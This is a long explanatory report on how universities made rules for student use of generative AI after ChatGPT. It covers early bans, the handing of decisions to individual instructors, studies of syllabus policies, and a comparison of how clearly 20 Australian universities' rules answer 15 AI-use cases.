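# How universities made rules for generative AI, and what that shows about decentralized governance

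## How universities make rules, and what ChatGPT changed

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. A student could type in an essay question and get a fluent answer within seconds, for free. Universities award degrees based largely on work that students write themselves, so they had to decide whether to forbid such help, allow it, or allow it on conditions. Most decided on their own, and over the next few years thousands of them wrote rules on student use of generative AI while the software kept improving.

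Before ChatGPT, every university had academic integrity rules, which covered plagiarism, cheating and unauthorized help, and included a procedure for punishing breaches. Each university also had an established way of making and changing rules, which affected what it could do quickly about ChatGPT.

### Levels of authority

University rules come from several levels, and each level must stay within the limits set by the levels above it. St. Cloud State University's *Policy Hierarchy and Implementing Procedures* lists the levels for one public university in Minnesota, from highest to lowest: federal law, state statutes, local ordinances, the policies of the state board of trustees, the university's own policies, and those of colleges, departments and programs.

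Governments and regulators tend to require universities to have integrity rules but let them write the rules themselves. In its standards for higher education, the Australian Government (2021) requires universities to have policies that uphold academic integrity and procedures for dealing with misconduct, to act against foreseeable risks such as cheating and plagiarism, and to explain to students what counts as misconduct. Each university decides what its students may do. The national regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), publishes advice on these duties, but the advice cannot add to them. In its *Guidance note* (2024) on integrity, TEQSA asks universities to make sure that their policies "evolve to respond to developments in technology", including AI. The previous version of the note dated from March 2019. Responsibilities are divided similarly in England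 and Wales, where the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews student complaints. The OIA says in *The good practice framework* (2018) that each university decides what behavior counts as academic misconduct.

A student needs to know whether a university text is a binding rule or guidance. A binding rule is a formal policy or procedure that can be the basis for a penalty, while guidance is official advice that explains or supplements the rule. At the University of Utah, policies, rules and procedures bind everyone and guidelines are recommendations, according to *About The Regulations Library*. Colleges and departments there may add their own policies if they do not conflict with the university's.

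Universities differ in the level at which they make decisions about AI. Under LSE's *Our Generative AI policy* for 2023–24, the London School of Economics prohibited AI in assessed work unless a department provided otherwise. The school later replaced this default with the three positions listed in LSE's *School position on generative AI*, which range from no authorized use to full authorized use. The department or the person running the course picks one. The University of Tartu, in Estonia, has no single university-wide approach. Its academic regulations give the decision to the teacher responsible for each course, on the ground that the teacher has the relevant expertise. However, at Tartu's institute of political studies, people other than the teacher judge misuse of AI, under the faculty's procedure for academic fraud.

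Many instructors elsewhere hold the same power through syllabus policies, which set the rules on AI use for their courses. A single course may also have more than one rule. The College of Europe, a postgraduate institute, by default restricts AI use in the master's thesis and forbids it in exams.

### How long a formal change takes

Universities are slow to change binding rules. At Utah, a new policy goes through drafting, consultation, a policy committee, the academic senate and the president before the board of trustees gives final approval. Valencia College's *How long does it take to develop a new policy* gives an average of six months or longer. The University of North Texas's *Frequently Asked Questions* allows twelve weeks or more for an uncomplicated action, such as deleting a policy or reviewing one without revising it. At the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the *University-Wide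 Policy Development Process* allots 60 days to the review stage alone, although some proposals qualify for a faster route. These are estimates from a few American policy offices, and nobody has measured the sector as a whole. A university that began drafting in December 2022 and took Valencia's average time would have had its policy in June 2023 at the earliest, after the spring semester.

Course reviews are even slower. The Australian standards require a comprehensive review of each course, including its assessment methods, at least every seven years, with lighter monitoring in between.

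Universities can avoid the delay in two ways. Utah can issue an interim regulation, which takes effect at once and goes through the full process afterwards. The university says the usual reason is a change in federal or state law. A university can also publish guidance instead. Virginia Tech describes its guidelines as optional and open to frequent change, and recommends reviewing them more often than its policies. Universities used both methods in early 2023.

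### Academic misconduct before 2022

The main academic offenses were already familiar. The OIA's list includes plagiarism (presenting someone else's work or ideas as one's own), collusion with another student, falsifying data, taking unauthorized material into an exam, and contract cheating (having another person complete the work, often for money). TEQSA's list for Australia is much the same.

The procedure the OIA recommended in 2018 has up to three stages. The university first tells the student in writing which offense it suspects and why, shares its evidence, and hears the student's reply. A member of staff can close the case at this point if the allegation was a mistake or the student admits a minor offense. Otherwise, an investigator who has not been involved in the case gathers evidence and writes a report. A panel holds a hearing if the allegation is serious or the two sides dispute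 the facts. The student can then appeal. The OIA thought 90 days was enough for the whole process.

The university carries the burden of proof throughout, so the student does not have to disprove the charge. The normal standard is the balance of probabilities, so the panel must find, based on evidence, that the student more likely than not committed the offense. Many universities also apply strict liability. A student who brings forgotten notes into an exam has committed an offense, and her intentions matter only when the panel chooses a penalty. In the OIA's examples, penalties range from a zero with a chance to resubmit to the loss of a doctorate.

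Universities did not apply these rules evenly, and inconsistent treatment of students was already an old grievance when AI arrived. In her 2018 article *A matter of discipline*, Mitchell, then Independent Adjudicator at the OIA, took up a complaint from *The Times* that penalties for plagiarism depended on the whim of the tutor.

Much of the evidence in plagiarism cases came from text-matching software. The best-known product, Turnitin, compares a student's paper with billions of web pages, other students' papers, and published journals and books, and produces a report marking the passages that match. The company states that the product does not check for plagiarism. A match may be a properly referenced quotation or a passage from legitimate group work, so an academic has to read the report and judge. But because the report identifies the matching source, the panel can compare it with the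 student's paragraph, and the student can see exactly what the accusation is based on.

The whole system depended on written work that students did unsupervised. In an exam hall an invigilator can see who is writing and with what, but for an essay or dissertation the university relies on the student's honesty, the matching software, and tutors who notice that a paper does not resemble the student's earlier work. The OIA accepted such a mismatch as evidence, provided the tutor could produce the earlier work for comparison.

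### Why generative AI fitted these rules badly

Plagiarism checkers look for text that matches existing sources, but ChatGPT normally composes new wording, so there is no source to match. In *Will ChatGPT get you caught?*, Khalil and Er (2023) had ChatGPT write 50 essays on various topics and ran them through two popular checkers, which largely failed to catch them. The result showed how little protection universities had left for take-home essays.

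Contract cheating had already exposed this weakness, since a custom-written essay is also original text. But whether a student bought an essay is a question of fact, and a purchase can leave evidence such as an advertisement, a message or a payment. Authorities could also pursue the seller. Australian law, for example, makes it an offense to provide or advertise an academic cheating service. ChatGPT was a free, general-purpose tool with many lawful uses, so authorities had no comparable target.

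The definitions were a further difficulty because plagiarism and collusion both presuppose another person. The University of Hong Kong's rules defined plagiarism as the use of "another person's work" without acknowledgment. In *About ChatGPT*, a message to staff and students, Ian Holliday, the university's vice-president for teaching and learning, announced that it would treat an AI tool "for these purposes" as another person. This meant the university did not have to rewrite its plagiarism policy in the middle of a semester. But the message prohibited all use without permission, while the plagiarism definition covered only *unacknowledged* use. A student who used ChatGPT without permission but declared its help would have broken the prohibition without, on the wording, committing plagiarism.

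A chatbot can help at any stage of the work, whereas a bought essay arrives finished. The College of Europe's rules cover the use of AI for comparing official documents, commenting on an argument, analyzing data, improving readability, drafting, rewriting and translating. Students had long received some of this help from friends, tutors and spelling checkers without anyone calling it cheating. Rule-makers therefore had to decide which kinds of help to allow, even under a flat ban. For example, LSE's strictest position, no authorized use, still lets students use AI tools for grammar and spelling unless the department or course convenor decides otherwise.

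Finally, AI use leaves no certain trace in the text. In December 2022 Eric Wang, Turnitin's vice president for AI, was confident that his company could detect the chatbots of the day. He argued in EdSurge's *Can Anti-Plagiarism Tools Detect When AI Chatbots Write Student Essays?* (2022) that they favor highly probable words and so leave a "statistical artifact". An AI detector uses such patterns to estimate whether AI wrote a text. However accurate the estimate is, it differs from a match because it gives the panel no original to compare with the student's paper. An innocent student has little to rebut it with except drafts, notes and her own account.

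### The first months

The first restrictions came within about two months of ChatGPT's release. On January 27, 2023, Sciences Po in Paris announced that it had emailed all students and faculty about a ban on ChatGPT and every other AI-based tool. Euronews (2023) and others reported it as a ban, and penalties could go as far as exclusion from French higher education. But the operative sentence only forbade students to use the software for written work or presentations "without transparent referencing", with an exception for supervised use in particular courses. Université Paris 1's *University Codes of Conduct in the Use of ChatGPT* (2023), a teaching handout from that June, reproduces the announcement and includes a question about whether Sciences Po students are never allowed to use ChatGPT. The correct answer is that they are sometimes allowed to. On that reading, Sciences Po had something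 close to a disclosure-based rule, which allows some AI use if the student declares it, so the ban did not have to be repealed to permit open use.

The University of Hong Kong went further on February 17, when Holliday prohibited AI tools in all classroom work, coursework and assessment unless the student had written permission from the course instructor. This was a permission-based rule, meaning that AI use is forbidden unless an instructor or assignment allows it. He presented it as an interim measure because courses were already under way and the university needed time for a campus-wide debate. The rule's weak point was enforcement. In *Universities afraid to embrace ChatGPT have missed the point of education*, the journalist Chow describes asking a professor how the university would enforce it and not getting a clear answer. In his message, Holliday said that a suspicious teacher could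 call the student in to discuss the work, or set an extra oral or in-hall examination. All of these options test the student again, which suggests that the university expected to prove little from the essay alone.

The University of Hong Kong was at first the only university in the city with such a ban, according to CGTN's *University of Hong Kong issues interim ban on ChatGPT, AI-based tools* (2023). Less than a week later, on February 22, Baptist University wrote to its students to ban ChatGPT for class work, also relying on its plagiarism rule, according to The Star's *Hong Kong’s Baptist University bans students from using ChatGPT for class work* (2023). By late March of the same semester, the city's universities had taken three approaches to the same software, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong education university approves use of ChatGPT in coursework* (2023). The Education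 University had approved it, the University of Science and Technology had left the choice to individual teachers, and the Chinese University had joined the University of Hong Kong in prohibiting AI unless the instructor decided otherwise.

The University of Hong Kong then opened ChatGPT to staff while a task force worked on rules for students, the South China Morning Post reported. On August 3, 2023, the university dropped its student ban, which had lasted five and a half months. Holliday said in *HKU drops ban on students using AI tools* (2023), from the city's public broadcaster RTHK, that the university had known in February that AI was the future but had lacked the policies to make its use fair to all students. Lingnan University had already reversed a ban too. RTHK also reported that the Chinese University let individual staff decide. Its position in March had been similar, but the press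 had called it a ban, which obscured how much discretion these early rules left to teachers.

Elsewhere guidance spread faster than binding rules. TEQSA consulted on its revised note during 2023 and finished it in February 2024, fourteen months after ChatGPT's release. In *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, LaFrance (2026) reviews earlier research and cites a 2024 finding that most universities had issued general guidance rather than enforceable policy, and had often left decisions to individual instructors. LaFrance also cites surveys by EDUCAUSE, an American association for technology in higher education, in which 23% of respondents in the 2024 study and 39% in the 2025 study reported that their institution had an acceptable use policy covering AI. These figures are only a rough guide to how many students had a firm rule to follow, because they are shares of survey respondents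 and an acceptable use policy may deal with data and software rather than coursework.

LaFrance's study uses documents from 2025 to cover the leading public university in each of the 50 American states. At these universities, decisions about teaching were typically made course by course, while the central administration handled data protection, approved tools and risk management. The universities had become similar in who made which decisions, but what a student could do with ChatGPT still depended on the course.

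### Decentralized governance

Political scientists and lawyers call this pattern decentralized governance, in which many bodies make their own rules on the same problem and no central authority decides for all of them. Rulemaking for generative AI was decentralized both among universities and within them, so a student taking five courses might have to follow five different rules.

The question is whether many local rulemakers can regulate something that keeps changing better than one central rulemaker can. Local bodies know their subjects and can revise a rule between semesters, but each has to find its own evidence and may repeat another's mistakes. A central body can gather the evidence once, but it may act late, and its mistakes affect everyone.

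## Instructors write the rules

Most universities that left AI rules to their instructors set a general principle centrally, for example that students must follow the rules of each course and disclose any AI they use. They also published sample syllabus statements, ranging from "no AI" to "full AI", which instructors could use, adapt or replace with their own. The academic integrity rules still defined the offense and the penalty. But because the offense was *unauthorized* help, whether a student who used ChatGPT had cheated could depend on a single sentence in the syllabus.

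### The sample statements

In the summer of 2023, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences issued three draft policies: "maximally restrictive", "fully-encouraging" and one in between. *AI Shapes Classroom Embrace*, in the student newspaper The Crimson, reports that the drafts have since spread through the college's syllabi. At the University of California, Berkeley, the Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, offered "Full AI", "Some AI" and "No AI" statements in the summer of 2025. The "Some AI" statement allows limited use but prohibits broad use that would count as plagiarism if a person had written the output, according to The Daily Californian's *‘On our own’* (2026). Holliday made the same comparison with a human author in his earlier message at the University of Hong Kong.

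Universities differ in how much they let instructors decide. In 2023–24, St. John Fisher University, a small private university in New York State, asked instructors to keep a common text unchanged and add one of three sentences prohibiting, permitting or requiring AI in the course. The common text told students to disclose and cite any use of AI and to check its output for errors and bias. *From Caution to Adoption* (Sabourin, 2026) describes how the university developed this policy. The University of Texas at Tyler also wants a category of AI use in every syllabus, but instructors may write the statement themselves, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Language for Syllabi*. The University of Minnesota has required a clear AI statement in every syllabus since July 2026. Under its *Syllabus Requirements Policy changes*, instructors still choose whether to allow or prohibit AI.

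Some campuses gave instructors no policy to work from. *A Workshop Series for Effective Use of AI in Uncertain Times* (2026) describes a campus that had decided against any policy statement. Many of its physics faculty did not know which uses of AI to allow, and some gave their students no guidelines. A workshop had them compare policies that colleagues in the department had written. Instructors elsewhere could copy from Eaton's *Syllabi Policies for AI Generative Tools*, a public document to which instructors submit their own course policies.

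### How common delegation was

Leaving decisions about AI use to instructors was already the most common approach at leading American universities in 2023. Of the 104 covered in *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2023), 57 did this, 10 allowed AI on conditions that included proper citation, and 37 were undecided or had not announced a clear position. The paper put none in a separate category for university-wide bans.

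McDonald, Johri and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, looked more closely at what universities gave their instructors. In October and November 2023 they searched the websites of the 131 American universities with the highest level of research activity, and found relevant documents at 116. Of these, 65 (56%) supplied sample syllabi, and 64 (55%) offered statements for a range of positions on AI use, most often three, such as "embrace", "limit" and "prohibit".

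McDonald and colleagues also classed 73 of the universities (63%) as encouraging AI and 31 (27%) as discouraging it. The first figure does not show clear support across the sector, because a university could be classed as encouraging if it gave plenty of guidance of almost any kind, as long as it did not discourage use. Many gave advice in both directions. Half supplied class activities that used AI, and 54% explained how to design assignments that deter students from using it. A student at a university classed as encouraging could easily have had five courses that banned ChatGPT.

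Parker and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison, covering 343 universities in five countries. According to the literature review in *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a study of Australian universities, they found that instructors had broad discretion, with differences between regions.

*Beyond Detection* (2026), by Díaz, Linio and colleagues at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, analyzed 91 university AI policies from a collection that a teaching center at Western University maintains. Forty-two policies allowed AI under certain conditions, 30 usually left the decision to the instructor, and 14 contained a total ban. These groups overlap because the researchers tagged each policy with every theme they found in it. When they gave each university a single label, 25 were "delegated to faculty" and 29 had their own framework, such as an AI committee or task force, which could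 be strict or permissive. Only 10 were "restrictive", and a university could get that label for including a "no AI" option. The collection is a poor guide to policies outside the United States, since 75 of the 91 are American.

The arrangement outlasted the first emergency. LaFrance found it at the flagship state universities in 2025. *The AI Imperative*, a study of 50 top American institutions presented in April 2026, also describes decentralized governance that gives instructors autonomy.

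### Why universities delegated

One reason was academic freedom, the principle that academics decide how to teach and study their subjects without direction from administrators or governments. A rule on AI determines which parts of an assignment students must do themselves, and that depends on what the course is meant to teach. A biology student who needs a short program to plot some data can reasonably get it from ChatGPT, while a student in a first programming course is there to learn to write one. Instructors already set a course's goals and assignments, so a central rule on AI would override their decisions about teaching.

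In a statement quoted in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, the University of California, Irvine, asks faculty to consider the context and objectives of the course, the progress of the students and the goals of the discipline. Eric Neuscamman, who teaches introductory chemistry at Berkeley, told The Daily Californian that one policy would probably not fit all courses because their sizes and formats vary so much.

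The argument is strong for individual assignments but supports little else. It does not justify leaving students without a rule, and Minnesota could require a statement in every syllabus without dictating its content. It also does not show that each instructor should decide what counts as proof of misconduct or how heavy the penalty should be, since the answers do not depend on the subject.

Administrators were also unsure what the right rule was. More than a third of the universities in the 2023 survey had no clear position. Sabourin cites a 2025 survey of American provosts (chief academic officers) in which half said their institutions were still developing AI policies and only 14% reported a comprehensive one. By delegating to instructors, a university avoided imposing one mistaken rule on every course.

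Finally, delegation was fast. An instructor can rewrite a syllabus between semesters, without the rounds of consultation and approval that a formal policy needs.

Of these reasons, only academic freedom is a reason to leave the choice with instructors permanently. Uncertainty and speed justify delegation only until the university has evidence and has had time to act, and by 2025 the universities had had more than two years.

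### The burden on instructors

After reading the guidance, McDonald and colleagues warned that delegation moved the work to people who often had neither the training nor the time for it. Universities advised instructors to break large assignments into stages, move work into class, hold oral exams, run their own questions through ChatGPT and collect writing samples. They advised instructors who welcomed AI to design exercises around it and have students document their prompts. McDonald and colleagues found no research cited in support of any of this advice. An instructor could spend a summer redesigning a course to follow it without knowing whether the new version would work better.

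Moorhouse, Yeo and Wan reviewed the guidelines of the world's 50 top-ranked universities in 2023. They warned that instructors without clear guidelines might become defensive and move more assessment into class, or become frustrated, Times Higher Education reported. Laura Nelson, a professor of gender and women's studies at Berkeley, recalled that the university gave "very minimal, if any, direction" before the summer of 2025.

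The fullest account of this work comes from computing, where AI could do standard assignments early on. Lau, Boroojeni and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design*, interviewed 13 computing instructors in May and June 2025, ten of them in the United States, and surveyed 169 more. Nearly all interviewees said neither their department nor their university had a policy that set out what to do. "We have to figure it out on our own," one said. Of the instructors surveyed, 85% were likely to change their curriculum because students used AI, but only 26% thought institutional policies and constraints helped them bring AI into their courses.

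The interviewees had little time to find out whether their new rules worked. One had built a chatbot for his course that guided students without giving them code. It recorded hundreds of conversations, but he had no time to analyze them. Another said his course would not have changed without outside funding. Lau and colleagues had chosen instructors who had already redesigned their teaching and so probably had more time and support than most. The survey respondents were volunteers, so the percentages describe them and not computing faculty in general.

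Instructors also had to enforce the rules they wrote. For *To Police or to Guide*, Gu, Santo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 American computer science instructors at nine institutions. The instructors reported that policing AI use was an extra burden and that their relationships with students were getting worse.

### What instructors wrote

The largest study of the resulting rules is Chirikov's *How Instructors Regulate AI in College* (2026), a working paper from Berkeley's Center for Studies in Higher Education. It analyzes 31,692 publicly available syllabi from one large public university in Texas, dating from 2021, before ChatGPT's release, to 2025. Chirikov used a large language model, the kind of software that runs ChatGPT, to classify the syllabi's contents, a task that would have taken people about 3,000 hours.

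Instructors at the Texas university adopted highly restrictive policies after ChatGPT's release, then relaxed them in every discipline except the arts and humanities, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026). Academic integrity was the main concern in 63% of course materials in spring 2023 and 49% by fall 2025, presumably counting only materials that mention AI. Over the same period, the share of syllabi telling students to attribute their use of AI rose from 1% to 29%. References to AI as a learning tool rose from almost nothing to only 11%.

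Instructors also began to set rules for particular tasks. Of the policies that mentioned each task, 79% prohibited AI for drafting or revising, 65% for reasoning and problem-solving, 20% for coding and technical work, and 17% for editing or proofreading. An instructor who banned all AI in one line had no reason to mention coding, so the 20% may understate how often students could not use AI to code. Revising and editing are also hard to tell apart. A student who asks ChatGPT to improve a clumsy paragraph could call the result revising, which most policies prohibited, or editing, which most allowed.

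The study covers only one university, and instructors elsewhere worked under different central policies. A language model did the classification, and AI rules are hard to classify even for people. In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, a second human coder judged how a university's rules applied to a case and matched the original classification in only 43 of 75 instances. With so many syllabi, random mistakes would largely cancel out, but consistently misreading one kind of rule would skew the results.

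The most serious limit is that a syllabus may not match what the instructor meant or enforced. Gu and colleagues caution that instructors do not always enforce their policies as written and do not write all of them down. *It's OK Because* (2026), a study of students' academic writing, distinguishes the instructor's intention from the formal policy for this reason. One student in the study thought it was acceptable to paste in AI-generated text because the syllabus allowed AI for generating ideas.

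Sabourin's study of St. John Fisher University helps to check the trend because people coded its syllabi, more than 3,300 over five semesters. They only compared each syllabus with the university's standard wording, so they had little to interpret. The share of courses that prohibited AI throughout fell from 57% in fall 2023 to 23% in fall 2025. The number of courses that required AI for at least some work rose from 14 to 79, and the number of syllabi without an AI policy fell from 107 to 23, although the collection had grown.

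| Semester | AI prohibited throughout the course | AI prohibited for at least some work |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2023 | 57% | 57% |
| Spring 2024 | 52% | 52% |
| Fall 2024 | 32% | 52% |
| Spring 2025 | 34% | 52% |
| Fall 2025 | 23% | 59% |

The largest drop in complete bans, from 52% to 32%, came in fall 2024, when the university changed the template. Until then, instructors had to choose one statement for the whole course. From that semester, they set rules for each assignment, and the university declared that all students could use AI for purposes such as personal study and brainstorming. The share of courses that prohibited AI for at least some work did not change. Many instructors who had chosen a complete ban may have wanted only a partial one, which the old template did not allow. The later drop, from 34% to 23%, is better evidence that instructors had changed their minds, because their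 options stayed the same. However, the university had added a passage to the template in the summer of 2025 encouraging thoughtful use of AI, which may have influenced some of them. Even then, more courses than before prohibited AI for some of the work.

Part of the change over time in the Texas figures also reflects new templates rather than thousands of separate decisions, if the instructors copied wording from their university or from colleagues.

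A smaller study shows how much the results also depend on who supplies the syllabi. Tong and colleagues examined 92 AI policies volunteered by American instructors, according to the National Communication Association's *What are we telling our students about AI?* (2025). Only 12 banned AI completely, and only 16 mentioned concerns such as plagiarism, far below the shares in Texas. Instructors willing to give researchers their AI policies have probably thought about them more than most.

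### Judgment or accident

To a considerable extent, the rules follow the skills that each course teaches, as they should if instructors chose them by judging what their subjects required. In Texas, instructors mostly prohibited AI for drafting and reasoning, which students practice by writing essays, and allowed it for proofreading, which doesn't change the argument. Choosing rules this way would also explain why the arts and humanities kept their restrictions.

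The Daily Californian, Berkeley's student newspaper, found a similar division among disciplines in 36 course policies it collected by writing to professors and department heads. Almost 60% of the courses allowed some use of AI, and 18 fell under the Academic Senate's middle statement. The only two that encouraged AI were advanced engineering courses, while every humanities course prohibited it. The humanities finding is less certain, since the same article mentions humanities courses that require students to disclose their use of AI. The sample is also small, and Nelson said some professors declined to share their policies.

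Some Berkeley instructors set different rules for different assignments in the same course. In one information management course, students are encouraged to use AI on the group project and the take-home final but not on the assignments that teach them the basics. A central office would have needed to know the assignments to draw that line.

Programming instructors gave similar reasons. Several interviewed by Gu and colleagues thought that students should not use AI in a first course, because they have to practice writing and correcting code before they can judge what a machine produces. One was much stricter with beginners, who were still developing their "debugging muscles". An instructor in the study by Lau and colleagues had intended to introduce GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, halfway through a course for 450 students. When he asked them to write a short function from scratch,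 a third scored zero, so he dropped Copilot for the rest of the course. This is the best case for local discretion, because he saw the problem in his own class and acted within the semester.

But instructors who teach roughly the same material to similar students also disagree. In *Editrail* (2026), a study of how to track students' use of AI in code, 8 instructors of introductory programming courses banned AI entirely, 12 allowed it under conditions, and none allowed it freely. Nearly all of them wanted to protect their students' learning. *Editrail* attributes the differences partly to personal philosophy. The share who banned AI, 40%, is twice the Texas rate for coding tasks, possibly because the Texas figure includes many courses in which code is only a means to something else.

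Some instructors set AI rules for reasons unrelated to their subject. Diana Negrín da Silva, a geography lecturer at Berkeley, prohibited AI because of its environmental effects. An instructor is entitled to that view, but it would apply equally to a chemistry course, and students in other classes may have lecturers who do not share it.

Enforcement also shaped the rules. Chirikov describes the changes in Texas as professional judgment, but also told Times Higher Education that outright bans may fade because they are hard to enforce. To the extent that this explains the changes, instructors relaxed their rules without deciding that AI was good for their students. The people Gu and colleagues interviewed worried about what AI did to learning, but most responded by making assessments harder to cheat on, for example with paper exams, and did less to change how students used AI while studying.

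Differences in rules between disciplines therefore seem to come mostly from judgment, while differences within a discipline seem more accidental. Philosophy and engineering courses have good reasons to set different rules, but two sections of introductory programming often differ because of who teaches them, which template the instructor started from, or whether the instructor wrote a rule at all. Students encounter both kinds of difference and cannot tell them apart. One instructor told Lau and colleagues that she had to keep assuring her students that using ChatGPT was not cheating in her class, because they were afraid to use it in front of her.

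Early evidence on learning does not show that either strict or permissive instructors chose better. *Does AI Policy Matter for Learning?* combined syllabi from across the Universities of Wisconsin, a state system, with a survey of the instructors about their students. The policies varied widely, but students' mastery of the material appeared unrelated to them. Each instructor may have picked a rule that suited the course, or students may have used AI in much the same way whatever the syllabus said. Many instructors suspected that students were breaking their rules.

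## How clear the rules were and whether students followed them

Instructors wrote many of the rules, but some assignments still came with no instructions on AI. Suppose neither the assignment nor the syllabus mentions AI, and a student wants ChatGPT to rewrite a clumsy paragraph she wrote for her essay. She is willing to declare the help. Whether she may use it depends on the default rule, which applies when the instructor and assignment give no instructions on AI. Some universities forbid AI by default, some allow certain uses, and some have no default.

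### Looking for an answer

At RMIT University in Melbourne, *Using AI in learning and assessments* directs students first to the assessment brief, the course website and the course guide. If these do not settle whether AI is allowed, students should ask the course or program coordinator before using it. This guidance has no rule for a student whose coordinator has not replied by the night before the deadline. It does require students to acknowledge any AI they use for an assessment, even for brainstorming. But acknowledging AI use does not make it permitted, so a student could fill in RMIT's acknowledgement template correctly and still have used AI without authorization.

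She could also look beyond the course to university guidance and binding policy. *Wording Matters* (Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 694 AI policies and guidance documents from 101 highly ranked American universities. The median university had six, from four kinds of office. Each kind of office tended to write about its own concerns. IT departments nearly always warned against giving confidential data to AI tools, while academic integrity offices more often mentioned penalties. A student may have to combine several documents to learn what she can do with one paragraph.

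Students have less searching to do where the university has a default. At Curtin University in Perth, *How to navigate Gen AI tools at Curtin* requires students to get permission from the unit coordinator, who runs the course, before using AI on an assignment, and then to declare what they used. If the assignment does not mention AI, students may not use it until the coordinator agrees. The University of Western Australia has the same default. Its *Using ChatGPT and other AI tools in your assessments*, updated in January 2026, allows students to use AI in an assessment only where the coordinator explicitly permits it.

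In 2024, a school at the University of Manchester had a disclosure-based rule, nearly the opposite of a permission-based one. Its guidance, *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, let students use AI "like any other resource" to generate ideas and plan their work, and quote its output with a citation, unless a course had its own instructions. The student with the clumsy paragraph would still have been unsure whether AI could rewrite it, because rewriting was neither planning nor quotation. A disclosure-based rule has to specify how much of the writing AI may do, which a permission-based rule can leave to whoever gives permission.

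In September 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, Harvard College still had no college-wide policy on AI in senior theses. Connolly and Rose (2026) reviewed the rules of its 50 concentrations (majors) that month in *Harvard Departments Split on AI Use in Senior Theses*. Eighteen restricted AI. Six of these banned it at every stage, and ten allowed it for research or data analysis but not for writing. Seventeen left the question to the student and the thesis adviser, and the leaders of another 14 were still developing a policy.

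In *Your agony aunt for AI*, an RMIT advice column for students, an expert explains that it is hard to determine a single set of rules for the whole university. That is a good reason to let courses differ, but it does not explain why RMIT has no default rule for courses that haven't set their own. Any instructor could override such a default with one sentence.

### Fifteen cases at twenty universities

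In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, Biranchi Poudyal of Charles Darwin University tested how often a university's documents contain an answer. Poudyal wrote 15 short cases in which a student uses AI and applied each to the public rules of 20 Australian universities, collected on July 21 and 22, 2026, for a total of 300 combinations. The student's conduct in each case was the same at every university, so differences in the results had to come from the rules or from how Poudyal read them.

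Twelve of the cases combined four kinds of help with three levels of honesty. AI supplied an outline, reworded the student's writing, drafted one paragraph that the student kept, or produced a major first draft. The student disclosed the help fully, did not disclose it, or made a false declaration. In the other three, the student found sources with AI and checked them independently, submitted references that AI had made up, or used and disclosed an AI outline although the assignment banned AI.

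For each combination, Poudyal read the binding rules first and then the official guidance, and chose one of five categories:

- *Clearly permitted*: the rules authorize the use directly and without conditions.
- *Permitted with conditions*: the rules authorize the use if the student meets stated requirements.
- *Potential policy breach*: a relevant rule may apply, but its scope or effect is ambiguous.
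- *Clearly prohibited*: a rule directly forbids the use.
- *Indeterminate*: the documents are insufficient or contradict one another.

Of the 300 combinations, Poudyal classified 120 (40.0%) as clearly prohibited, 97 (32.3%) as potential breaches, 27 (9.0%) as conditionally permitted and 56 (18.7%) as indeterminate. None was clearly permitted. Universities that allowed AI on condition that students acknowledge it fell into the conditional category, so the absence of clear permission does not mean that the universities opposed AI.

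The totals slightly overstate how clear the rules were for a student whose assignment does not mention AI, because 20 of the 120 clear prohibitions come from the case in which the assignment banned it. In the other 14 cases, 153 of the 280 combinations (55%) were potential breaches or indeterminate. In those combinations, even a student who found and read every document would not have known for certain whether she was breaking a rule.

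Poudyal also measured how much the universities differed on each case, using normalized Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a set of items is spread across categories:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ) / ln(5)

Here pᵢ is the share of universities in category i, and an empty category adds nothing to the sum. Dividing by ln(5) makes the scale run from 0, when all universities fall into one category, to 1, when they are spread evenly over all five.

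In one of the 15 cases, a student declares that AI rewrote her language. This was a potential breach at eight universities, permitted with conditions at five, clearly prohibited at five and indeterminate at two, which gives shares of 0.40, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10. Multiplying each share by its natural logarithm and changing the sign gives 0.367, 0.347, 0.347 and 0.230, which add up to about 1.290. Dividing by ln(5), which is 1.609, gives H = 0.801. The universities split in the same way on the case of a disclosed AI-drafted paragraph, and these two cases had the highest H in the study.

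| Case | Permitted with conditions | Potential breach | Clearly prohibited | Indeterminate | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI outline, disclosed | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 0.697 |
| AI rewriting, disclosed | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.801 |
| Major AI draft, disclosed | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 0.749 |
| Sources found with AI and checked | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0.381 |
| References made up by AI | 0 | 8 | 11 | 1 | 0.525 |
| AI outline, disclosed, but banned by the assignment | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.000 |

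### Disagreement and missing answers

H does not measure whether the rules were good or clear. Five universities permitted the declared rewrite with conditions and five prohibited it, but all ten gave a clear answer, and both answers are defensible. Curtin University's *Using Gen-AI*, a library guide, requires students to get permission to translate written work into English because the university is testing their English. Another university might assess only the argument. These differences do students little harm, since a student normally attends one university and needs to know only its rule.

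H is much lower for the case of the checked sources, but mostly because 16 universities gave no answer. Their students could not tell what the rule was, so they could not follow it or argue against it. In general, the universities were clearer about AI-written text that stayed in the essay than about help that left no text behind. Rules on authorship and original work already covered a paragraph written by someone else, but few universities had needed a rule on who suggested an outline.

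Curtin and RMIT show that a default rule can make guidance much clearer. Neither university's binding rules addressed AI in any of the 15 cases, so the outcomes depended on guidance. Curtin's guidance required written permission, and Poudyal found only one indeterminate case there. RMIT referred students to their course requirements without setting a default, and ten of its 15 cases were indeterminate.

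Curtin's one unanswered case must have been the one about checked sources, because four universities had no unanswered cases and the other 16 all lacked an answer on sources. Yet Curtin's library guide lists searching for sources among the uses that need permission. Either Poudyal did not collect the guide, in which case a student could just as easily miss it, or Poudyal did not think it settled the case.

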